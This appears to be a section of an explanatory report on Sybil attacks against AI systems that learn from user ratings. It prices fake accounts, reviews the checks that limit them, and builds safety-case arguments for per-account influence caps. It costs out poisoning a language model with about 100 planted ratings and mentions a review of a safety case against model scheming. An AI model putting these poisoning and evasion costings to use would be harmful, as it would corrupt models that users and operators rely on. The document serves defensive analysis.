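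The team found 17 vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* names the four that supplied the study's prices: SMSActivate, 5Sim, SMShub and SMSPVA. In the index's own description, the number is five. Averages give more weight to vendors with more verifications in stock. SMSPVA told Reuters that it operates legally and serves testers, marketers and people who want to protect their personal data.

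The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average verification prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The average was $1.02 for WhatsApp, $0.89 for Telegram, and between $0.10 and $0.12 for Amazon, TikTok, LinkedIn, X and Instagram.

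Fake accounts are expensive to verify with phone numbers from Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo identification. Elsewhere a vendor can charge much less per verification than the price of a SIM card, since one card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. But the high price of Japanese numbers doesn't protect a platform that also accepts cheaper British ones. A Facebook account verified with a Russian number can post about American elections, and most readers won't notice.

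WhatsApp and Telegram are different because other users can see an account's phone number and country code, so someone who wants to pass for a local voter needs a local number. The Cambridge team examined eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections and found that fake-account prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. It found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. The team attributes the rise to demand from influence campaigns. This explanation fits the pattern, but stricter checks by the two apps before an election could also raise prices.

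### From a verification to a working account

An account requires more than verification, and verification sometimes fails. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers often carry data that identifies them as business numbers, which many platforms block, whereas a number on a physical SIM card looks like any customer's. If a vendor charged ten cents per attempt, verifying an account would cost about 48 cents on average at a 21% success rate and about 11 cents at 90%.

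Failed attempts can also lead a platform to ban the internet address they came from, so an attacker needs a supply of addresses that look ordinary. Some vendors route traffic through mobile networks to provide them. The account may then have to age, since some systems give new accounts little influence. Some small vendors build up a history for each account by hand. Upkeep also costs money, because a platform may later ask for another verification code, and a buyer who paid for a single verification may no longer have access to the phone number.

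Finished accounts sometimes sell for less than the price of a verification, although these extras suggest that price is a minimum. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports accounts on X and Instagram on sale for about one euro cent each, a tenth of the average verification price. Sellers presumably verify accounts in the countries where it is cheapest, sign up by email where they can, or sell accounts that have already earned them money elsewhere.

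### What €252 buys

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran the latest in a series of purchase experiments for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga. Between September and November 2025, they published 126 harmless posts on seven platforms from their own 28 fake accounts. They paid ten sellers to promote the posts and received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views from 30,011 different fake accounts. They report a cost of €252, but also report the same total for a separate test with advertisements. If the figure is right, each account cost the buyer less than a cent.

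That price covers hiring an account for a task or two, and the seller keeps it. Someone who wants to influence a system that learns from likes or star ratings may therefore never need to own a Sybil identity.

Four weeks later, the researchers checked how much of the activity was still online, and five weeks later they checked how many of the accounts the platforms had removed.

| Platform | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Accounts removed | Activity still online |
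|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% |

(The report's text and its table disagree about TikTok.)

On average, the platforms removed half of the accounts, compared with 13% in 2024. At each platform's removal rate, an attacker who wanted 100 accounts left after five weeks would need to start with about 556 on X but only 104 on TikTok.

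Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues regard a high price for fake accounts as a sign that a platform works harder to prevent them. VKontakte, a Russial social network, fits this explanation, but X doesn't, because its fake accounts were among the cheapest even though it removed most of them. A seller who delivers likes within days may not care if the account is removed weeks later.

Removing an account also doesn't undo what it did. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts but left most of their activity in place. A company that trains a model on ratings would have the same problem unless it also discarded the ratings of deleted accounts. Even that may come too late, because a company that updates its model as often as Cursor does could release many versions that learned from an account before a check after five weeks removed the account.

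These removal rates cover accounts that sellers use for cheap bulk orders. Accounts kept for a single careful campaign are probably harder to find, and this kind of experiment doesn't sample them.

### Accounts that run themselves

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also tried to automate account creation by connecting services that supply phone codes and email addresses to a program that filled in the sign-up forms. The program opened accounts on TikTok and YouTube without meeting a CAPTCHA, and on X and Instagram with a CAPTCHA-solving service. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the automated accounts immediately. VKontakte accepts registrations only through its phone app, which the program couldn't operate, but the researchers expected that an AI system controlling a phone could.

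A second program ran the accounts. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote posts from prompts in a spreadsheet, other models made the pictures and videos, and a commercial tool published everything on all seven platforms. After the initial setup, nobody had to intervene. The program followed a fixed sequence, so this is weaker evidence than if an AI agent had decided for itself how to open an account and what to do with it. But it shows that the work of maintaining a believable account, which once limited how many a person could run, can now be automated at very little cost.

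According to Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, older fake accounts mostly promoted one another, while newer ones use generated text to join real conversations, often below posts by journalists or influencers. Cyabra classified as fake 22% of 3,622 profiles that discussed a Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025. Its analysts reviewed the results by hand, but nobody knows the true number of fakes, so the figure depends on Cyabra's judgement.

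### What platforms count

Meta (2026) told a committee of the UK Parliament that it acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025. Its automated systems found 99.9% of these before any user reported them. This percentage excludes fake accounts that nobody noticed.

The total is also hard to interpret. In recent years it has ranged from 687 million to 1.4 billion a quarter. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the total includes personal profiles made for a business or a pet and excludes the millions of sign-ups that Meta blocks every day. The total could therefore fall because Meta got better at blocking sign-ups. TikTok removed 147.7 million fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Dhaka Tribune, and 86.3 million in the next, according to Diplomat Nepal (2026). That drop could likewise mean either that people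 made fewer fake accounts or that TikTok caught fewer of them.

An estimate of how many fake accounts remain is more useful for a per-account limit. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Five percent is equivalent to 500 accounts out of 10,000. But Facebook's fake accounts belong to many owners who want different things, so they don't form one coalition.

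Meta's evidence to Parliament also gives some idea of how large a single coalition can be. In the first half of 2026, the company broke up six influence networks from Iran, Russia, China and Pakistan, which averaged about 240 Facebook accounts and 120 Instagram accounts each (about 1,450 and 704 in total). Meta may have missed larger or better-hidden networks, and commercial operations can be much bigger. Meta removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres during 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

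### CAPTCHAs and computational puzzles

A CAPTCHA is meant to require a few seconds of human attention for each account, but attackers can buy that attention from people who solve puzzles all day. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, found services that charged about $1 for a thousand solutions, which adds 50 cents to the cost of 500 accounts. Software can now solve many of these puzzles too. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, report that their program solved all the image puzzles it received from Google's widely used system. Harder puzzles shut out people with poor sight or limited English sooner than they stop such programs.

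Proof of work, as in the puzzles Douceur described, requires computing time for each account. If a processor core rents for five cents an hour, a one-minute puzzle costs an attacker less than a tenth of a cent. An old phone might need many minutes for the same puzzle. To raise the attacker's cost to even ten cents, the operator would have to ask honest users for two hours of computing on a comparable processor.

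### Phone numbers and payments

A phone check limits fake accounts through the supply of SIM cards, so its strength depends on how a country sells them. Governments have begun to act against SIM farms. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass legislation against them. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling Russian verifications, though some still sell other countries' numbers from Russia. In October 2025 the police agency Europol announced that investigators had shut down a service with 40,000 active SIM cards, whose customers had created more than 49 million accounts.

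A platform can raise the price of fake accounts by rejecting virtual numbers, or numbers from countries where they are cheap. This would also exclude honest people who live in those countries or can't afford a phone contract. People who share a phone would have to share an account, and someone with a work phone and a private one could have two.

A fee lets the operator set the price of an account directly. In 2023 X tested a charge of $1 a year for new users in New Zealand and the Philippines, about ten times the average price of a verification. A fee identifies people only as well as the payment method does. If the platform accepts cryptocurrency, one person can pay for any number of accounts. Someone with stolen card details can make other people pay. Card companies check their customers more carefully, so a limit of one account per card holder would be stricter than the fee alone, but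 it would exclude people without a card.

An attacker may also earn the money back. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake accounts that were ready to run advertisements on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. These cost more than ordinary fake accounts, especially on YouTube, but were still affordable. Friedman and Resnick pointed out that a fee also keeps out some honest people. Few people would pay to rate a chatbot's answers, even though many would pay to use one.

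### Genuine devices

Device attestation checks that an account comes from a real phone with unmodified software. The server sends the app a random number. A protected part of the phone, or the company that makes its operating system, checks the device and signs a statement that includes this number. The server verifies the signature. An emulator has no valid key to sign with, and an attacker can't reuse an old statement because the number changes each time. This kind of check defends against the cheap fake clients in *MPAF*.

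The attacker now needs real phones, which Shejwalkar and colleagues priced at about $25 each. Attestation proves that a phone is genuine but doesn't show how many accounts someone has already opened with it. Apple's DeviceCheck is a partial remedy. It stores two bits per device for each developer and keeps them even after the owner erases the phone. A platform can use one bit to mark a phone that someone has already used to register an account. The mark remains when the phone is sold, so the next owner may be unable to register.

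Fraudsters have responded with farms of real phones, each of which can pass attestation. Antipov (2026) reports in *Скам как стартап по подписке* (Russian for "scams as a subscription startup") that they build these farms from equipment sold on online marketplaces, and that a complete cloud service for running scams costs $3,000 a month. Attestation also excludes people who use only a web browser, have a very old phone or have replaced their phone's operating system.

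### Identity documents

A document check relies on the state's effort to give each person one identity. The user typically photographs a passport or driving licence and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. The platform can keep a coded version of the document number to recognise a second attempt with the same document. Some countries' documents contain a chip with a digital signature, which is much harder to forge than a printed page.

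Photographs are a weak form of this check. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported on a service that sold realistic images of fake documents for $15. 404 Media used one of the images to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. Still, $15 is about 150 times the average price of a phone verification on Instagram. In the purchase experiment, the NATO centre's researchers left VKontakte out of their advertising test because of its government-run identity verification, which suggests that stricter checks have some effect.

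Document checks exclude more people than any of the other barriers discussed so far. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others, such as people who criticise their government, have a document but good reasons not to show it. A platform that collects documents also has to protect them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents by breaking into a supplier's system.

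### Personhood credentials

A per-account limit doesn't require the operator to know who anyone is. It only has to know that a new account doesn't belong to someone who already has one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a credential that proves this and nothing else. They set two requirements:

- **A limit on credentials.** The issuer gives each eligible person at most one, and takes steps against transfer and theft, such as making credentials expire.
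- **Unlinkable pseudonyms.** Each service sees a different pseudonym. Services can't connect a person's pseudonyms with one another, and the issuer can't trace what the person does, even if they all cooperate.

These requirements appear to conflict, since a service has to recognise a person who comes back without learning anything that another service could recognise. Cryptography can satisfy both. The user's phone creates a secret number s and sends the issuer only a hash of it, a scrambled value from which nobody can recover s. After checking that the person is new, the issuer adds this hash to a public list. When the person opens an account with a service called v, the phone calculates the pseudonym

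N = H(s, v)

where H is a hash function. It then sends N with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement is that the hash of s is somewhere on the list, and that N comes from the same s.

If the same person tries to open a second account with the service, s and v are the same, so N is too, and the service can refuse. Another service has a different v and receives a different N. Nobody can link the two pseudonyms without knowing s. The service also can't tell which entry on the list belongs to the user, so the issuer's enrollment records don't help it identify them.

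The limit applies to each issuer separately. If a service accepts credentials from five issuers that don't compare their records, one person might open five accounts, which is still far fewer than 500. A dishonest issuer is more dangerous because it could list any number of invented people, and the zero-knowledge proof would hide which accounts were theirs.

Governments are building something similar. European Union law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and the wallets have to support pseudonyms. In 2024 a group of cryptographers objected that the planned design used ordinary digital signatures, which services could compare to recognise the same person. A wallet with this weakness could still limit people to one account each, but they would have less privacy.

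### World ID

World, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded under the name Worldcoin, runs the best-known private system. It issues a credential called World ID to people who let a device called the Orb photograph their eyes. The Orb converts the pattern of each iris into a string of bits, and World compares it with the strings of everyone already enrolled. If none is similar enough, World treats the person as new.

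This comparison has to be extremely accurate because each newcomer could match any earlier member by chance. If two different people's codes matched once in a trillion comparisons, a newcomer to a system with a billion members would have about a 0.1% chance of being wrongly rejected. If they matched once in a billion, the chance would be about 63%. World chose irises because faces are too similar for a search on this scale. To reduce the risk of a leak, it now splits each code into pieces held by separate organisations, which can compare codes without any of them seeing a whole one.

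The original World ID protocol then follows the steps above. Its public list is a Merkle tree, in which the system hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value remains. A tree with 30 levels has room for about a billion people, but proving membership takes only 30 hashes. The pseudonym, called a nullifier, depends on the service and the action, so a site could allow one vote per person in each poll without being able to link a person's votes in different polls.

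More than ten million people had enrolled in World by 2025. In May of that year it opened in six American cities, and the owner of the dating app Tinder announced a trial in Japan. In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority barred the company from paying people for iris scans, because payment could undermine free consent. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, ruling that it had not properly assessed the risks and had used cryptocurrency to induce consent. Such payments also matter for security, because people who enrolled only for the money have little reason to keep the credential for themselves.

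World ID excludes anyone who lives far from an Orb, has certain eye conditions or doesn't want to give a company an iris scan.

### Renting, selling and stealing verified identities

All these checks establish who was present at registration, but they don't prevent that person from handing the account to someone else later. A market for World IDs appeared before the system had officially launched. In May 2023 the news outlet BlockBeats reported that buyers in China could pay $30 or less for accounts that people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya had verified.

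Idena, a smaller network, gave one identity to each person who attended an online session where all members solved puzzles at the same moment. This met Douceur's condition of testing everyone at once, and one person could hardly solve two sets of puzzles in the time allowed. Members who passed received cryptocurrency. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, found that some participants paid other people to attend and controlled the resulting accounts. The test of personhood had worked as intended, since real people had solved the puzzles, but by May 2022 a small number of these "puppeteers" controlled at least 40% of all accounts and almost half of the rewards.

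An issuer can make it harder to buy and sell credentials. If credentials expire, the buyer has to bring the seller back for another check. World's app can ask for a selfie and compare it with the photograph from the Orb, which stops a buyer who has only the login, but not one who pays the seller to take the selfie. The issuer can also let people reclaim a credential by verifying themselves again. This helps victims of theft and makes buyers wary, since a seller could reclaim the credential after selling it.

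The seller also takes a risk, because if a service bans a pseudonym, the person behind it can't register there again with the same credential. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might want a high price to risk a ban. But someone who has never used the service loses nothing from a ban, and unlinkable pseudonyms prevent other services from connecting the ban to them.

With phone checks, one farm can supply a buyer with any number of accounts, whereas with personhood credentials, 500 accounts require either 500 people who are willing to sell or unable to protect themselves, or an issuer who cheats. At the reported $30 each, 500 credentials would cost $15,000, compared with about $50 for 500 phone verifications on Instagram. But the same person can sell access to many services, just as one SIM card serves hundreds of platforms. Competition between sellers could then push the price for any one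 service much lower.

AI agents make rented identities easier to use, because one program can run all 500 accounts once their owners have handed them over. A personhood credential doesn't show whether a person or a program is using the account. This matters for a per-account limit only if the program controls several people's credentials. Someone who lets an agent rate films for them still has only one account's influence.

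## How the assumed number of attackers enters a safety argument

A company that lets its users change a model may have to show that this is safe. In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also includes the scope in which the safety case holds. A developer can treat the number of accounts an attacker controls as a claim, which needs evidence, or as a limit on the scope. If the number only limits the scope, somebody still has to judge how likely an attack with more accounts is.

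### The premises

For a system that averages clipped contributions, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each account moves the model by at most C/m.
2. At most k accounts collude, and kC/m is less than δ.
3. A total movement of less than δ is harmless.
4. Therefore, no attacker causes harm.

The system's code enforces only the first premise. An engineer can check this by sending the server an oversized update and confirming that the server shortens it.

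The operator can test whether a movement of δ is harmless by moving copies of the model by increasing amounts in various directions and checking how they behave, but first has to decide what counts as harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the six reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

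The value of k depends on the money and motives of people the operator doesn't know. DeepMind's safety case also relied on a premise about people, namely that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled the evidence for this premise as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. They also found counterexamples. One was a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. A single documented coalition of more than k accounts would be a similar counterexample to the second premise.

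The premise also has to count every account that pushes in the same harmful direction, whoever owns it. Suppose 200 accounts are enough to cause harm, and two companies each use 120 to make a chatbot disparage the same rival. Neither company has enough accounts to cause harm alone, but together they have 240, and they may not even know about each other.

### The coalition that breaks the argument

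Setting kC/m equal to δ gives the smallest coalition for which the argument fails:

k* = δm/C

In the running example, m is 10,000, C is 1, and ordinary users together contribute 0.02 along the attacker's chosen direction. If the operator sets δ at 0.02, the point at which the attacker would match ordinary users' combined contribution, k* is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 accounts. These would cost $20 at 10 cents each, roughly the price of a phone verification for Instagram, or $1,000 at $5 each, roughly the price of one with a Japanese number. These figures are illustrative and exclude failed attempts and account upkeep.

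A smaller C raises k*, but possibly by less than the formula suggests. With C = 0.5 and the same δ, k* would be 400. However, a smaller C also shortens honest updates. If they were all at the old clipping limit, halving C reduces the honest contribution from 0.02 to 0.01. If δ has to match that contribution, k* stays at 200.

The formula also assumes that an attacker's influence depends on a share of the total. Hillel and colleagues found that about 100 poisoned ratings, even among 10,000 ordinary ones, could plant a claim in a language model, at least in multiple-choice tests. If 100 ratings are enough regardless of the number of honest ones, an attacker needs 100/r accounts in a system that counts at most r ratings per account. The table compares the two kinds of system, with r = 5 for the second.

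| Accounts in total | Accounts needed if δ = 0.02 | Cost at 10 cents | Cost at $5 | Accounts needed if 100 ratings are enough | Cost at 10 cents | Cost at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | $20 | $1,000 | 20 | $2 | $100 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | $200 | $10,000 | 20 | $2 | $100 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | $2,000 | $100,000 | 20 | $2 | $100 |

In the second kind of system, adding honest users doesn't make the attack harder. Even under the strictest cap, one rating per account, an attacker needs only 100 accounts, which cost $10 at the lower price. An operator could make the attack harder by training on a random tenth of all ratings, since the attacker would then need to submit about 1,000 ratings to get 100 into the training data, but this would also discard nine tenths of honest users' ratings.

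The true number for a commercial chatbot could be much higher or lower than 100, so an operator would have to measure it on its own model before relying on either half of the table.

### Repeated updates

The bound kC/m covers a single round of averaging. If the attacker's pushes add up from round to round and each account may take part in s rounds, the coalition needed falls to

k* = δm/(Cs)

where m is now the number of accounts in a round. With no limit on participation, a single account reaches δ after 200 rounds in the running example. Gboard's older and newer limits of 8 and 3 rounds per device would give a k* of 25 and 67 respectively.

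Honest users may undo some of the damage between rounds. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a trigger they had planted. Suppose that honest users remove a tenth of the accumulated movement in each round, while the attacker's k accounts contribute in every round. The movement then levels off at ten times a single round's push, because at that point honest users remove as much as the attacker adds. In this case k* is 20, however long the attack lasts. But honest users can only correct what they notice, and they may not notice a false claim about an obscure company.

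Anyone making a safety argument therefore has to state the period it covers. For a model that learns continuously, k also has to include accounts the operator has already banned, unless banning an account removes its past contributions. An attacker who runs 50 accounts at a time and replaces them all every week will have used 200 after four weeks.

### The attacker's budget

One way to support the premise about k is to argue that a larger coalition would cost too much. If accounts cost p each, an attacker with budget B can form a coalition of at most B/p accounts. At 10 cents each, $1,000 buys 10,000 accounts, or 50 times k*. The argument would work against this attacker only if an account cost more than $5.

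*Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* compares the cost of an attack with what the attacker stands to gain. An attack is worthwhile only if the value of the goal divided by the cost of an identity exceeds a critical value, which depends on the application and the attacker's objective. In the running example, the critical value is 200, so the attack is worthwhile at 10 cents per account if success is worth more than $20, and at $5 per account if it is worth more than $1,000. Many companies would value a chatbot's recommendation at far more than either amount.

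The argument from cost is weaker against attackers who don't have to buy accounts. A spammer may already own thousands and can reuse them at almost no cost, and others can rent accounts for a single task. The argument is also weaker against an attacker with political aims, who may accept a financial loss.

An operator can at least measure the price of accounts on its own service. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer who has testers try to get past an AI assistant's safeguards. The developer estimates the effort this takes and uses it in a quantitative model of the risk. An operator could similarly ask testers to get 200 accounts past its checks and record the hours and money they spend. The result would include the failed attempts and upkeep that market prices leave out, though an experienced fraudster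 might do the same work for less.

### Test purchases

Buying fake accounts or their services shows what an attacker can get. In the NATO centre's latest experiment, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid a small sum and received activity from about 30,000 fake accounts. An operator of one of the platforms tested could therefore hardly assume that an attacker has fewer than 200 accounts.

Buyers can receive far more or far less than they order. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also ordered comments on advertisements. After 72 hours, Instagram showed 340% of the expected number, X about 25%, YouTube about 21% and TikTok none. A safety argument that divides an attacker's budget by an advertised price could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much the attacker can buy.

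The results also go out of date. The average share of fake accounts that platforms removed fell from about 20% in 2021 to 13% in 2024, then rose to half in 2025. A safety argument based on any one of these years could have been badly wrong about another.

A test purchase gives only a lower bound on k, because someone with more money or better contacts could buy more. Cryptocurrency records give some idea of the sellers' scale. Between November 2023 and November 2025, one seller based in Russia received an estimated $265,000 and one based in the United Kingdom about $124,000.

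Records of real attacks are evidence of the same kind. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three rival AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its chatbot, Claude. They wanted to train their own models on the answers, and Anthropic doesn't suggest that they tried to poison Claude. They used resellers of access to Claude, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

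A coalition of 20,000 is 100 times k* in the running example, and would equal k* in a system with a million accounts. The accounts did not all serve one purpose, because the reseller mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. But someone did run that many accounts on a language model service, so a safety argument cannot assume that nobody would. The example also gives reason to doubt that paid access alone would prevent such an attack.

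### Detection rates and the accounts nobody finds

An operator who knows what share of Sybil identities it detects can estimate how many remain. If it detects a share d and has found F accounts, about

F · (1 − d)/d

are still active. Suppose that it has found 1,800 accounts belonging to one coalition. If it detects 90% of them, 200 remain, exactly k* in the example. If it detects half, 1,800 remain.

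The operator doesn't know d, because undetected Sybil identities look like honest users in its records. The only fake accounts it knows about without having detected them are its own, so it can open or buy test accounts, keep them secret from the detection team and see how many the team catches.

Even if the team catches all 100 test accounts, the true detection rate could be as low as 97%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, an attacker who spends $1,000 on 10,000 accounts at 10 cents each can expect 300 to survive, which is more than k*. Attackers may also hide their accounts better than the testers do, and no number of test accounts can rule that out.

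### A joint cap on new and unverified accounts

An operator can avoid counting the Sybil identities among new accounts by treating the whole group as a possible coalition. The system first clips each contribution as usual, then adds up the contributions of all new or unverified accounts and divides the sum by m. If the result is longer than a fixed maximum g, the system shortens it to length g, as ordinary clipping would if the group were one account.

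The group's contribution then has a length of at most g, whether it contains 50 Sybil identities or five million. An attacker can also cancel what honest newcomers would have contributed, so the change due to the attack can be as large as 2g. If the attacker controls k_v verified accounts as well, the argument requires

2g + k_v · C/m < δ

With δ = 0.02 and g = 0.005, this allows up to 99 verified attackers. The operator still has to justify assuming there are no more than that, but verified accounts are much more expensive than unverified ones. At $30 each, the reported price of a World ID in 2023, the 100 accounts needed to exceed the limit would cost $3,000.

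The joint cap only requires the operator to record which accounts are new or unverified. It doesn't need a graph of friendships, as SumUp (Tran and colleagues) does, or an assumed number of Sybil identities, which the Influence Limiter's log(n/c) loss depends on.

This protection also reduces the influence of honest newcomers. In the example, a cap of 0.005 gives the whole group the influence of 50 accounts. If 3,000 honest newcomers all want the same correction, such as better answers in their language, each has one sixtieth of the influence of an established user. Newcomers who disagree with one another lose less influence, because their contributions partly cancel out and the total may stay below the cap.

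Attackers can also use the cap to stop the model from learning from new users, though they can't move the model beyond the limit. Suppose honest newcomers contribute 0.004 in a useful direction, which is within the cap of 0.005. An attacker adds 1,000 accounts that all push in an unrelated direction, with a combined contribution of 0.1. To bring the total down to the cap, the system divides everything by about 20, which reduces the newcomers' contribution to 0.0002. At 10 cents per account, the attack costs $100.

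The cap also has to cover repeated updates. A group allowed to contribute 0.005 per round could reach δ after four rounds, so the operator would need to cap the group's total contribution over the whole period that the safety argument covers.

### Waiting for accounts to age

If accounts leave the capped group when they reach a certain age, an attacker can open 200 accounts and wait, but must pay to maintain them in the meantime. If each account costs 10 cents to open and $1 a month for an ordinary-looking internet address, opening 200 accounts costs $20, and keeping them for three months brings the total to $620.

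Removing fake accounts also forces an attacker to open more of them. If a platform removed half of all fake accounts every five weeks, an attacker who wanted 200 to survive for 15 weeks would have to open 1,600. However, the accounts that survive the first check are probably the best hidden, so the platform may miss them again. An attacker can also buy or steal accounts that are already old enough.

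An account's age can therefore delay an attacker, but it is weak evidence that the account belongs to a separate person. If an operator lets at most 20 accounts leave the group each month, an attacker would need at least ten months to get 200 through. But honest newcomers wait in the same queue, and on a platform that gains thousands of users a month, most would never leave the group. Letting accounts leave only through identity checks avoids this problem but excludes people who can't or won't pass them.

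### Making extra votes unprofitable

An operator can try to make false votes worth less than they cost, instead of limiting their number. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, work out the best way to do this for a choice between two alternatives. They call a voting rule false-name-proof if no voter ever benefits from casting extra votes.

If extra votes are free, the best false-name-proof voting rule is nearly useless. It selects an alternative that receives every vote and otherwise decides by coin toss, even if the result is 100 to 1. A later paper, *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025), proves that no rule can combine false-name-proofness with an incentive to take part and three other desirable properties.

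Wagman and Conitzer assume that the first vote is free and that each extra vote has a cost. Let v be this cost as a share of what winning is worth to the voter. If both alternatives have at least one vote, their rule selects the leader with probability

min(1, 1/2 + v · lead)

where the lead is the difference in votes. With v = 0.15, a result of 5 to 3 gives the leader a probability of 0.5 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.8. One more vote for the leader raises this to 0.95. The extra 0.15 is worth exactly what the vote costs, so the voter gains nothing by casting it. Wagman and Conitzer prove that no other false-name-proof rule that treats both alternatives equally and encourages people to vote follows the majority more closely.

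The rule requires only a minimum cost for each extra vote, relative to the value of winning, and no assumption about k. The result is random only when the lead is below 1/(2v), and close results become rarer as the number of voters grows. Wagman and Conitzer prove that the probability of selecting the majority's choice therefore approaches 1.

How many voters this takes depends on v. Suppose that an account costs $5 and winning is worth $1,000 to the attacker. Then v is 0.005, and any lead of 100 votes or more settles the result. If an account costs 10 cents, v is 0.0001 and the lead has to be at least 5,000. A vote of 6,000 to 4,000 would give the majority only a 70% chance of winning. An attacker could still buy 2,000 votes for the losing side and raise its chance from 30% to 50%, but the extra 20 percentage points would be worth $200, which is what the votes would cost.

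The protection fails when several people share the cost. Suppose the vote is tied at 2 to 2 and v, the cost of an extra vote, is 0.15. If each of A's two supporters casts one extra vote, A's probability of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so each supporter gains 0.3 at a cost of 0.15.

To prevent this, Wagman and Conitzer propose a second rule. When an alternative already has x votes, one more may raise its probability of winning by at most v/x, because x supporters could split the cost. A lead of 5 to 3 now gives a probability of only 0.5 + 0.15/3 + 0.15/4, or about 0.59. With many voters, these increases add up to about v times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. For v = 0.1 and a majority of two to one, the majority's choice wins about 57% of the time, however many people vote.

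The choice between the two rules therefore again depends on an assumption about collusion. One rule is accurate but assumes that nobody shares costs, while the other allows for any coalition but is close to tossing a coin. Both also assume a maximum value for winning, because a larger prize makes v smaller.

These rules suit a decision between two versions of a model better than continuous training, and an operator may not want to leave such a decision to chance. Wagman and Conitzer (2014) extend the analysis to arbitrary costs of extra identities in *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*. In *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*, Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012) instead accept that some votes may come from false names and propose a statistical test for evaluating the result afterwards.

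### When to reopen the argument

Account prices, detection rates and the number of honest users all change after an operator writes its safety argument. In its summary of the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes developing a safety case as an ongoing process in which developers may need to keep revisiting their assumptions.

Dynamic safety cases are meant to organise this work. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), Denney and colleagues first presented the idea, and Cârlan and colleagues proposed a version for advanced AI in 2024. Lee and colleagues build on such proposals by connecting the claims in a safety case to live measurements. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, finds a similar pattern of "continuous recertification"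 in fields where failures are dangerous.

For a per-account limit, the operator can work out in advance which measurements would undermine the argument. The table gives possible triggers for the running example, where k* is 200 and the attacker can spend $1,000.

| Measurement | Trigger | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a working account | Below $5 | The attacker can afford more than 200 |
| Accounts contributing in a round | Below 10,000 | The coalition needed is smaller than 200 |
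| Survivors among 150 secret test accounts | One or more | At 10 cents each, more than 200 of 10,000 fake accounts could survive |
| Largest coalition found | 100 accounts, if the detection rate may be only 50% | As many again may remain |
| Accounts needed to plant a claim in a copy of the model | Below 200 | A movement below δ is not harmless |
| How often the joint cap takes effect | A sudden rise | Someone may be silencing newcomers |

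At 10 cents per account, the first trigger condition is already met, so the operator would have to make accounts more expensive, raise k*, or rely on a joint cap instead of on the attacker's limited budget.

A system can have many accounts in total but few that rate answers on a particular subject. If only 500 of the 10,000 accounts ever rate answers about medicines, and the system updates that part of the model separately, k* for that part is 10. The operator should therefore measure m for each subject and language in which harm is possible.

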